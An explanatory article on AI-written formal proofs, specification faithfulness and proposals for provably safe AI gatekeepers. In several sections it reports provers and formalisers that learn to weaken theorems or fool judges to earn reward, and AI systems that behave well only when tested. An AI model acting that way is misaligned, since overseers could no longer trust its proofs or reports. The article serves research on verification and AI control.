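seL4's developers know that one of the assumptions is false. Their proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the hardware model includes every way in which information can travel, but the model leaves out timing. A program might still learn something about a secret from how long the kernel takes to respond.

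## What happens when AI writes the specification, the model and the proof?

Formal verification used to take experts years, which ruled it out for most software. Language models now write proofs cheaply. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) puts the cost of verifying cryptographic code with AI agents at a few dollars per line of Rust. The agents wrote about 5,100 theorems with 125,000 lines of proof.

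A proof checker accepts or rejects AI-written proofs without anyone having to read them. But it doesn't check whether a theorem means what somebody intended, and language models now write many of the theorems too.

### No crashes in 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presents proofs that Claude wrote with the verification company Theorem. The proofs cover security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and the work exposed bugs that had gone undetected for years. They run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

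The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it unusual inputs. Each library has one or more harnesses, or entry points, which are small programs that pass a string of bytes to the library and check for errors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports the claim that, for 239 of these entry points and every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so testing could never cover them all.

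*Pre-QED* (2026), which calls the project OSS-Verify, explains that the existing test harness defines correct behaviour, so nobody wrote a new specification. This prevents Claude from choosing an easy theorem, but the theorem is only as demanding as the harness. Some harnesses compress data, decompress it and compare the result with the original, so a proof that they never fail also establishes that the data survives the round trip. If a harness only opens an image file, the proof shows only that opening the file doesn't crash the library. The proof would still hold if the library decoded every image upside down. *Pre-QED* questions whether harnesses designed for testing are suitable for verification.

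The proofs also assume that a formal description of the RISC-V processor and of Linux processes is accurate, and they cover only single-threaded programs that contain all their own library code. Most phones and laptops use other processors, so they run a different compiled version of the library, which the proofs don't cover. The proofs are still good evidence about the source code.

### Signal's encryption, down to machine code

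Three weeks later, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, described proofs about libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. These proofs establish much more specific properties:

- **Handshake secrecy:** an attacker can't learn the key that two people agree on when they start a conversation.
- **Authentication:** a message that appears to come from Alice does come from Alice.
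- **Forward secrecy:** someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after a theft, the conversation becomes private again once the two devices have exchanged fresh keys.

An agent wrote the specifications in Lean under human guidance, and a separate team of agents wrote the proofs. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. The result was about 6.5 million lines of proof resting on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how 64-bit ARM processors execute instructions. (Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, give a lower figure of over three million lines of proof.)

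EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks, that the verified program is a small command-line tool that uses libsignal to start one-to-one conversations and exchange messages, and that the proofs exclude key generation. All the theorems would still be true if a phone generated predictable keys, which an attacker could guess and use to read the messages.

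The strength of the guarantee also depends on what the proof assumes about the attacker. A computational proof allows the attacker any feasible calculation and assumes only that certain basic cryptographic operations are hard to break. A symbolic proof assumes that nobody can decrypt a message without the key. The computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. For attackers with a future quantum computer, the team proved handshake secrecy symbolically, so that proof couldn't reveal a weakness in the encryption method itself.

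### How a false claim became a theorem

Anthropic took its specifications from existing tests, and people guided the agent that wrote DeepMind's specifications. In other projects, a language model translates an informal claim into a formal statement, which is called autoformalisation, and nobody checks the result. Some researchers hope to use autoformalisation to check the reasoning of language models. A formaliser would translate each step of an argument into Lean, and a prover would try to prove it, which should be impossible if the step is wrong.

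Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, give an example where this went wrong. They took a correct step that contained the number 45 and changed this to 51, which made it false. The numbers fit a step such as

if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45,

which is correct because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. With 51 in place of 45, a faithful translation says that the conclusion holds for every real number x that satisfies 3ˣ = 5. There is one such number, about 1.465, and for that x the value of 3ˣ⁺² is 45. This is a counterexample, so Lean can prove the altered claim false.

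Kimina, a language model trained to write Lean statements, made x a natural number instead. Since 3¹ = 3 and 3² = 9, no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. An "if … then" statement is true when its condition can't be met, so Lean would accept a proof that 3ˣ⁺² is 51, or that it is a million. This is vacuous satisfaction, the same fault as in a refund model where no refund can happen.

When Kimina was given the correct version of the step, with 45, it made x a real number. It could therefore assign the right type, but it used the wrong one when the right type would have made the statement false.

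### How often the statement is wrong

To find out how common this is, Cornish and colleagues collected 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that people had marked as free of errors. GPT-5.2 then introduced a mistake into each step. Eight AI systems translated both versions of each step into Lean, and a prover tried to prove and to refute each translation. This method could detect error induction, where the translation turns a valid step into a false statement, and silent correction, where it turns an invalid step into a true one.

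The main score is the percentage of translations that have one of these faults or are not usable Lean. Suppose a system translates 100 pairs. The prover refutes 6 of the valid steps and proves 30 of the altered ones, and 20 of the 200 translations are not usable Lean. The score is then (6 + 30 + 20) / 200, or 28 per cent. This is a lower bound on how often the system is unfaithful, because the benchmark counts no fault when the prover can neither prove nor refute a statement. The benchmark also misses any translation that has the right truth value but the wrong meaning. For example, a system that translated every valid step as 0 = 0 and every altered one as 0 = 1 would get 0 per cent, the best possible score.

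All four systems trained specifically for formalisation had high rates of silent correction. Goedel was the best of them at translating correct steps, but on the three harder problem sets it was also the most likely to turn a false step into a true statement. The four general-purpose language models silently corrected far fewer mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had better overall scores than Goedel on every set, and stronger models have appeared since.

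Three language models judged that 97.8 per cent of the alterations made the step wrong, as intended, and leaving out the doubtful ones changed no score by more than 0.01. Cornish and colleagues suspect that the specialised systems did worse because they were trained to produce Lean statements that have proofs. But these systems have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the general-purpose models, so size may explain part of the difference.

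*Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested translation into Lean on 227 statements from university textbooks on analysis, topology and algebra. A good translation has to compile, which shows that its grammar and types are correct, and make the same claim as the textbook. The benchmark flags 18 statements that are false as printed or lost some context when they were extracted. A faithful translation of a false statement is also false and can't be proved, so a low success rate for the prover can be a sign of good translation.

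Specifications for programs have similar problems, even when they are supposed to be the correct answers. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark in which AI systems write programs and prove them correct in Lean, with the help of agents based on three different language models. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the benchmark's 161 reference specifications, and an AI system that matched every reference would have reproduced them. CLEVER's developers accepted all 80 findings.

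### Why rewarding proofs weakens statements

A Lean statement can compile and still omit an assumption, weaken the conclusion, change a quantifier or replace the claim with an easier one nearby, as *CAM-Bench* (2026) points out. Suppose the shop wants a proof that the payments for any request add up to no more than the price of the order. Its software sometimes pays twice after a lost confirmation, so the claim is false. Several similar statements are nevertheless true:

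| Change | Statement | Why it is true of the faulty software |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker conclusion | No single payment exceeds the price | Each of the two payments equals the price |
| Different quantifier | For some request, the payments add up to no more than the price | A withdrawn request has no payments |
| Extra assumption | If the bank confirms every payment, the payments add up to no more than the price | The software pays twice only after a lost confirmation |
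| Impossible assumption | If a request is both open and closed, the payments add up to no more than the price | No request is both |

People usually notice a translation error that makes a statement too strong. If the translation omits an assumption that the claim needs, the statement is normally false, so the proof fails and someone looks for the cause. A statement that is too weak can still be proved, so weak statements are over-represented among proved statements.

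An agent that redrafts its specification whenever a proof fails is more likely to end up with a wrong specification when the software is faulty. Suppose one draft in ten is accidentally too weak to rule out a fault such as making a payment twice. If the software is correct, the agent soon proves a faithful draft and stops. If the software has the fault, a faithful draft can never be proved, so the agent keeps redrafting. After 20 independent drafts, the chance that at least one is weak enough to pass is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

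Training can have the same effect on a language model's behaviour. If developers reward it for each accepted proof, a weakened statement earns the same reward as the intended one and is easier to prove. Training reinforces whatever earned the reward, so the language model can learn to weaken statements without any intention to deceive.

According to *SemantEq* (2026), some developers use a second language model to judge whether each translation is faithful, then use its verdicts to train the formaliser or filter its output. This penalises the mistakes the judge notices, but Cornish and colleagues point out that judges can overlook subtle errors. Training against a judge also rewards the errors it overlooks, so a judge that performs well on ordinary translations may do worse on those from a formaliser trained to satisfy it.

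The contracts that programmers attach to functions allow similar shortcuts. A contract has a precondition, which the calling code must meet, and a postcondition, which the function then guarantees. For example, a function that finds a name by repeatedly halving a list works only if the list is in alphabetical order. If the AI omits that precondition, the proof fails. The AI can correctly add it, or it can require the list to have exactly one entry, which also makes the proof succeed but makes the function useless to a program with a thousand customers. If the prover also checks that program, the check will fail, so a contract that is too narrow is easiest to miss when nobody verifies the calling code.

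Counting proofs can also mislead about progress, even when every statement is accurate. *ProofVMM* (2026) describes a session in November 2026 in which an agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash worked on an open research problem. Lean accepted all 21 of its theorems, but none was on the critical path to the result, and the problem was no closer to a solution. The agent had proved numerical bounds and general facts of algebra, but it hadn't constructed the Turing machine that the result required or settled any of the five assumptions that the result rested on. A person had guided the choice of tasks throughout, so the agent wasn't solely responsible.

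### Models that run but describe something else

When a language model writes the model of a system, the theorem can express exactly the property the engineers want and still be about the wrong system. SysMoBench tests for this mismatch by having language models describe real software in TLA+, the specification language that MongoDB's engineers used. The descriptions had almost perfect syntax but scored only about 46 per cent for conformance to the code.

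SysMoBench includes Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. Etcd is a useful test because it uses Raft, a protocol that many papers and textbooks describe. A language model can accurately describe Raft and all its safety properties from what it has read, without following Etcd's code. But Etcd differs from the published protocol in places. For example, when the group of servers changes, a server in the published protocol uses the new membership list as soon as it adds the change to its log, whereas an Etcd server waits until it applies the change. A proof about textbook Raft could miss a bug that this delay causes.

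Specula, the tool by Cheng and colleagues, addresses this by checking an AI-written model against both the software's logs and the safety properties. If the shop's logs contain a double payment, the AI has to add that step to the model, and the model checker will then report that the total exceeds the price. The AI could still get a pass by weakening the property about the total, so the remedy works only if the AI can't change the properties.

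A November 2026 study of AI-written world models, which describe how an environment responds to actions, found a larger gap. Of 135 models of games, 134 passed the mechanical checks, but only 28 matched the reference. A wrong model could pass if, for example, it ignored diagonal lines in noughts and crosses but still made the players take turns, kept them off occupied squares and ended every game. An agent could prove that its strategy never loses in this version and then lose to a diagonal in the real game.

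An inaccurate formal model can still be useful for finding bugs. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the code of a software kit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and timing errors. Engineers can confirm each bug by running the real code, so it doesn't matter much if the formal model that revealed it was wrong. They can't confirm in the same way that no bugs remain, because that claim depends on the formal model having left nothing out.

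Anthropic and DeepMind avoided AI-written models of each program by verifying the machine code directly. They still needed a description of how the processor works, but it applies to every program, so there are more chances to find errors in it.

### Separating the author from the prover

The simplest precaution is to stop the AI that writes the proof from changing the statement it has to prove. DeepMind's provers worked on specifications that were already approved. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a similar arrangement for the cryptographic library in Windows. People review the main properties and the formal version of the published standards, and agents write the proofs and any intermediate properties. Deterministic programs, not agents, compile the code and check the proofs.

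Separating the formaliser from the prover prevents the prover from replacing a hard theorem with an easy one, but it can't correct a statement that was wrong from the start. The two were separate systems in FaithformBench, so Kimina produced its false theorem without having to prove anything. Separation at the time of use therefore isn't enough if training has already biased the formaliser towards provable statements. Cornish and colleagues suggest also training formalisers on incorrect claims, so that the formalisers learn to preserve mistakes, but haven't tested this.

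Comparing two independent formalisations can expose mistakes in temporal logic, but comparing theorems this way needs some care. Any two theorems are logically equivalent, even unrelated ones such as Fermat's Last Theorem and 1 + 1 = 2. Comparison tools therefore have to limit the steps that a proof of equivalence may use.

### Trying to prove the opposite

A prover can also try to refute a statement. To refute "for every x, if P(x) then Q(x)", it looks for an x for which P(x) is true and Q(x) is false. If it finds one, either the translation or the original claim is wrong.

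This test doesn't catch the theorem about 51. A refutation would need a natural number that satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and there is none. The prover has to try a different statement, with the same condition and the opposite conclusion:

if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² ≠ 51.

This can also be proved for natural numbers. If the same condition leads to both a conclusion and its opposite, nothing can satisfy the condition, so the original theorem is vacuous. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes two automatic checkers, one that searches for counterexamples and one that looks for vacuous statements. It adds that finding many defects still requires understanding what the statement is supposed to mean.

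The weaker conclusion in the refund example, "No single payment exceeds the price", shows why. It is true, so it can't be refuted, and it isn't vacuous, because the shop makes payments every day. But nothing in it shows that the shop cared about the total paid.

### Trying the statement on examples

Examples can catch this kind of error. The shop writes down a run in which the software pays £40 twice for a £40 order, and marks it as unacceptable. The statement "No single payment exceeds the price" allows this run, so it is too weak. The shop can also write down acceptable runs, and a statement that forbids any of them is too strong. A computer can usually check both kinds of example quickly, without a proof.

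The same method works for programs. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, an empty list counts as a correct sorting of 3, 1, 2. This example shows that the specification should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. The output 1, 1, 1 would show the same omission, and would also expose the flaw in a repaired specification that compared only the lengths of the lists.

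DeepMind's team did this on a larger scale. They put two old bugs back into test versions of the Signal program, and the agents proved that each bug violated one of the symbolic security theorems. Those theorems are therefore strong enough to rule out two mistakes that programmers have made. This is weaker evidence that they would rule out mistakes nobody has made yet, and two is a small sample for a program this complex.

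The examples have to come from someone who understands the requirement. If the AI that overlooked double payments also writes the examples, it will probably overlook them again. The AI can still help by proposing unusual runs for a person to accept or reject, as PICK does for temporal logic.

### Reading the statement

People may have to read only a theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), for example, Claude took 11 days to produce a 13-million-line proof containing 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody has to check what the intermediate theorems mean, because a badly chosen one can't make Lean's kernel accept a false conclusion. The final statement takes one line. Mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for centuries, and Lean's mathematical library already contained a version to compare it with.

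Software rarely has such a statement. At 100 lines an hour, reading the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proofs would take one person 260 hours, or about six and a half working weeks. That is far less than the 65,000 hours needed to read the proofs themselves, and it is feasible for a program that protects millions of people's messages. It may still be too much for an ordinary company's internal software.

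Short specifications need careful checking too. Half of the CLEVER specifications, which describe small programming exercises, contained arguable errors. Careful checking is also slow. For *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), four experts in Lean and mathematics spent about eight person-months marking where formal statements matched or departed from their informal originals.

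Those experts also had to supply the surrounding definitions, because some statements can be read in more than one way and the verdict depends on the reading. For example, some algebra textbooks require every ring to have a multiplicative identity, written 1, and others don't. A Lean theorem about rings with a 1 faithfully translates a sentence about rings from the first kind of book, but is too narrow for one from the second. A reviewer who sees only the sentence and its translation can't tell which definition applies, so they also need the pages where the author defined the terms.

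## Could proofs guarantee that a highly capable AI is safe?

People know fairly well what a compression library or an encryption program should do, so they can judge whether a specification captures it. Some researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems that act in the wider world and may be more capable than the people overseeing them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main proposal.

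Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't give enough confidence in such a system. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only during the test. They point to bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. This is a good argument for theory, but bridge designers use estimates and safety margins, which don't prove that a bridge will stand.

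### A gate between the AI and the world

The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI's output against both and issues a certificate that others can inspect. The output takes effect only if the verifier approves it, so the AI can remain a black box.

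The program that blocks unchecked refunds is a small gate of this kind, but its rule covers only database entries. Dalrymple and colleagues also want rules about consequences, such as whether anyone comes to harm. To check such rules, the verifier must determine what an action could lead to.

They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Low level | Middle level | High level |
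|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 2: rules in English that an AI interprets | 4: formulas in which neural networks supply the meaning of some words | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
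| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: tests that would cover every input if they ran forever | 9: a proved upper limit on the chance of failure |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, but a high level for one component doesn't make up for a low level in another. For example, a level 9 verifier with a level 1 world model gives a correct proof about a simulator, but the simulator itself may be wrong.

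A certificate can be much simpler than the system it covers. For the car whose network halves its distance x from the middle of the lane at every step, the function B(x) = |x| − 1 is a certificate. The car starts within a metre of the middle, where B is at most 0, and B is above 0 anywhere further out. B also never increases from one step to the next, because |x/2| − 1 ≤ |x| − 1, so the car stays within a metre of the middle forever. Finding such a function can be hard, but an AI can search for it, and the verifier only has to check these three conditions.

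### Chances and unknowns

Given a state and an action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, so it doesn't have to predict the exact outcome. Using a set instead of a single distribution lets it represent ignorance of the odds as well as risks with known odds.

Suppose an AI manages a town's electricity. According to records, the main generator fails on between 0.5 and 1 per cent of evenings, and a failure causes a blackout only if demand is high. If demand is high on half of all evenings, independently of failures, the chance of a blackout on any evening is at most 0.5 per cent, or 1 in 200. If the engineers don't trust the estimate of demand, they can allow demand to be high or low on any evening without assigning a probability. The chance of a blackout is then at most 1 in 100. If the safety limit is 1 in 150, the system meets it under the first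 model but not the second. However, the second model's bound still holds if a heatwave keeps demand high for weeks. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling human behaviour without probabilities in the same way, because a model of it could hardly be both precise and understandable.

The world model may itself be wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, whatever happened before, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

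(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With one step per second and an ε of one in a million, this gives about 92 per cent for a day and 7 per cent for a month. Guarantees over long periods therefore need extremely accurate models. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, including for situations that nobody has observed.

### If no proof turns up

An output without a proof is blocked. For systems that can't just stop, Dalrymple and colleagues want a trusted backup that can bring the system to a safe state. Engineers would verify the backup separately, ideally with weaker assumptions about the system's surroundings.

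They can also approve the AI for a limited period, after which the system switches to a safe mode unless someone has verified the AI again. The proof may then need to show only that the backup could still take over. In the electricity example, the AI could use the town's battery in any way during the next hour, as long as it left enough charge for the backup to supply the hospital until morning.

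This makes proofs easier to find, but it works only where a safe state exists and the backup can reach it. If proofs are rare, the backup will run most of the time and the town will get little benefit from the AI.

### Is proof the only way?

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further and call proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). They want computers to run only proof-carrying code, which comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Chips would check the proof and block any code without a valid one, and drones and laboratory machines would have similar locks. An AI could write the code and the proof but not the checker, which can be as short as 300 lines of Python. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) says "provable" means that the laws of physics make the harm impossible.

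They expect that most of the powerful systems people deploy would not be neural networks. A network would learn how to do a task, and an AI would then rewrite what the network had learned as ordinary, verified code. Tegmark (2025) conjectures in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that more intelligent networks can express a larger share of their knowledge as code. He also reports that AI systems given only a formal specification produced a verified program in 82 per cent of cases in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean.

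AI has since verified much larger programs, but this doesn't test the conjecture, because those tasks began with a specification. Nobody has a specification for recognising a pedestrian. Copying a network into code as a long list of multiplications is easy, but that code is as hard to verify as the network, so the rewriting has to find a structure that a proof can use. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that this may require an AI that is already as capable as people, which some researchers would consider too late.

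Tegmark and Omohundro base their claim that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI on Gödel's completeness theorem. In first-order logic, a statement that is true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. A safety property that can't be proved from the axioms is therefore false in at least one model. They conclude that there must be a way to violate the property, which a powerful AI might find.

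This is right for a computer with finitely many states and a complete description. But if the axioms allow other models, the property may be false only in an unintended one. Imagine a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and pays a stranger if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program never pays. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that the program never pays. In the models where it does pay, the payment comes at a step numbered by a non-standard number, which no real run reaches.

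Tegmark and Omohundro point out that real computers are finite, which rules out this example. But even on a finite computer, the shortest proof may be too long to write down. A weakness can also exist without being usable. Nobody can prove that an intruder won't guess a random 256-bit key at the first attempt, but the chance is 1 in 2²⁵⁶. The argument is a good reason to want proofs for locks and firewalls that a capable AI might attack, but it doesn't show that every system without a proof will fail.

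### The undecidability objection

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that even if somebody built a safe AI, nobody could prove it safe, because such systems are too complex, keep adapting and act in unpredictable surroundings. Rice's theorem, from computer science, seems to support this. It implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given kind of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do.

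The refund rule shows why. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever pay an unchecked refund. Take any program Q, and write a new program that runs Q without access to money and then pays a stranger. The new program breaks the rule exactly when Q finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. (If such a test existed, one could write a program that applied the test to itself and then did the opposite of what the test predicted.)

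Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that they don't need to verify arbitrary programs, because they can design programs with a proof in mind. If the payment routine always looks for a completed check first, the program obeys the rule whether or not Q finishes. The gate can also refuse any program it can't decide about. Rice's theorem allows a gate that admits no unsafe programs, provided it also rejects some safe ones. The theorem doesn't settle whether a highly capable AI can do useful work through such a gate.

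### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The more serious objection is that the physical world can't be modelled precisely enough for strong guarantees. NASA's engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. Biology is even harder to model. In 2022 a leading simulation of a whole cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a deliberately tiny genome. Predicting what a new virus does to a person could require simulating years of activity in trillions of cells, and detailed data about that person's body.

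Supporters answer that a model can be accurate without being exact. A forecast that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if it doesn't give the exact temperature. As with abstraction, a model that allows more than the real system can do still supports valid proofs, though it can cause false alarms.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can carry out an elaborate harmful plan only if the world is predictable, in which case people can model it too. This is less convincing, because the AI needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out every such plan. Their other reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them openly. That is true, and it lets outsiders challenge the assumptions, but they can still be false.

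Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal has only "moved" the problem, since someone must now show that the world model matches the world. Moving a problem can still help if the new problem is easier. Engineers can measure how fast a valve lets water into a tank, and a proof can turn that measurement into a guarantee that the tank never overflows. For an AI that gives personal advice, the new problem is predicting how people react to what it tells them, which is no easier than the original one.

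Hatfield-Dodds also says that the weights of large networks are far beyond what verification tools can handle. This counts against proofs about the network itself, but a gate that checks only outputs doesn't need such proofs. Two other objections are that ordinary code won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and that an AI kept as a passive tool is easy to turn into an agent. A user can ask the AI for the best next action, have a robot carry it out, and repeat. A gate prevents this only if every action has to pass through it.

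### The DNA machine

Both sides give the example of machines that make DNA to order, which someone could use to build a dangerous virus. Tegmark and Omohundro want such machines to work only with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Supporters answer that they meant something simpler, a list of safe sequences approved by a board of experts.

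These are different rules, and they need very different proofs:

| Rule for the machine | What the proof depends on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Make only sequences on an approved list | The program that compares sequences, and the machine's lock | The board approves something dangerous, or useful new sequences have to wait |
| Refuse certain known pathogens | The same, plus a definition of a match | Someone alters a pathogen, or orders it in pieces and joins them |
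| Refuse anything that could help a virus enter a human cell | Reliable limits on which molecules can bind to each other | A sequence does harm in another way, for example by producing a toxin |
| Refuse anything that could harm human health | A model of disease and of what buyers do with the product | The model is wrong |

Present methods could prove that the software obeys either of the first two rules. The third needs a conservative model of biology, and it is hard to be sure that the model is conservative enough. One suggestion is to compare every protein a virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and to reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This check would block some helpful gene therapies, yet it could still miss influenza viruses, because they attach to a sugar on the cell surface.

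Dalrymple and colleagues ask for both narrow and broad rules. They mention machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, but their worked example covers any sequence that could help produce a pathogen, a toxic chemical or another harmful substance. The critics are right that nobody can prove this broader property today. The approved list is a good answer if the narrower guarantee is enough.

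### What happened to the £59 million programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed these ideas with £59 million through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a plan to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. Some teams would build tools for modelling and proof, a new non-profit effort would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning, and other teams would apply the results. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that there were nine application teams.

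In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, shortly before applications for its main phase were due to close. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says the programme would probably have chosen no team, because general-purpose AI was likely to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, though existing projects could run to completion. *Safeguarded AI* attributes the decision to AI advancing faster than expected, which it says disproved the idea that developers might keep AI with dangerous uses out of public reach. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can run the AI without it.

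Nora Ammann then replaced Dalrymple, who stayed on as an adviser. Ammann adds in the May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on open-source tools that let many AI agents produce verified software, starting with cybersecurity. One demonstration Dalrymple had in mind was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. By December 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency was inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team would then attack the software. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

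ARIA gave up the planned physical demonstrations before they could show whether a gatekeeper works, so the change of course is not evidence that the original proposal fails technically. Its reasons concerned the pace of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement, and they do count against the hope that powerful AI would reach the public only through gatekeepers. The programme has moved to software, where even the critics think proofs are useful, although Dalrymple's stated reasons for the move were urgency and faster feedback. Energy grids and medical devices remain on Ammann's list of possible later applications.

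Ammann also says that AI's usefulness for this work still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof from an untrustworthy AI, but it can't detect whether the AI left something important out of the world model.

### Guarantees that need a model of people

Current methods can prove properties of a bounded component under stated assumptions. Some of these guarantees hold no matter how people behave. The refund rule is one example, because the formal model allows customers and the language model to do anything, and the payment program still waits for a check.

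This approach fails when the harm depends on how people respond. Suppose the rule is that an AI adviser never persuades anyone into a ruinous investment. If the model allows people to react to any message in any way, then even a greeting could lead to a ruinous investment, and the verifier has to reject every message. The verifier can approve a message only if the model excludes some reactions, and somebody has to show that real people don't react in those ways. The rule also needs a definition of persuasion that separates the AI's influence from decisions people would have made anyway.

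Large groups are easier to model than individuals. Engineers can justify a range for the electricity demand of a million households because it follows patterns they can measure. But a new tariff that makes everyone charge their cars at midnight could push demand outside that range.

| Guarantee | What it needs besides the proof |
|---|---|
| The payment program never pays before a recorded check | Correct records, compiler and hardware |
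| A messaging program keeps its messages secret | Unpredictable keys and encryption that is hard to break |
| Blackouts stay below a certain rate | Tested limits on demand, weather and equipment failures |
| An AI adviser never manipulates its users | A definition of manipulation and a validated model of how people respond |
| An AI never contributes to a catastrophe | A validated model of society, including other AI systems and whatever people do with the AI's output |

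Nobody has the models that the last two guarantees need, but narrower guarantees can still reduce the same risks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI chips that provably work only in certain places or for a limited time, or that have a remote off switch. Such a chip could limit what a dangerous AI does without anyone having to predict how people would respond to the AI. It would have to resist physical tampering and would have no effect on an AI running on other chips. Buyers would also need to know that the proof applies to the particular chip they have, which Ammann lists as an open problem.
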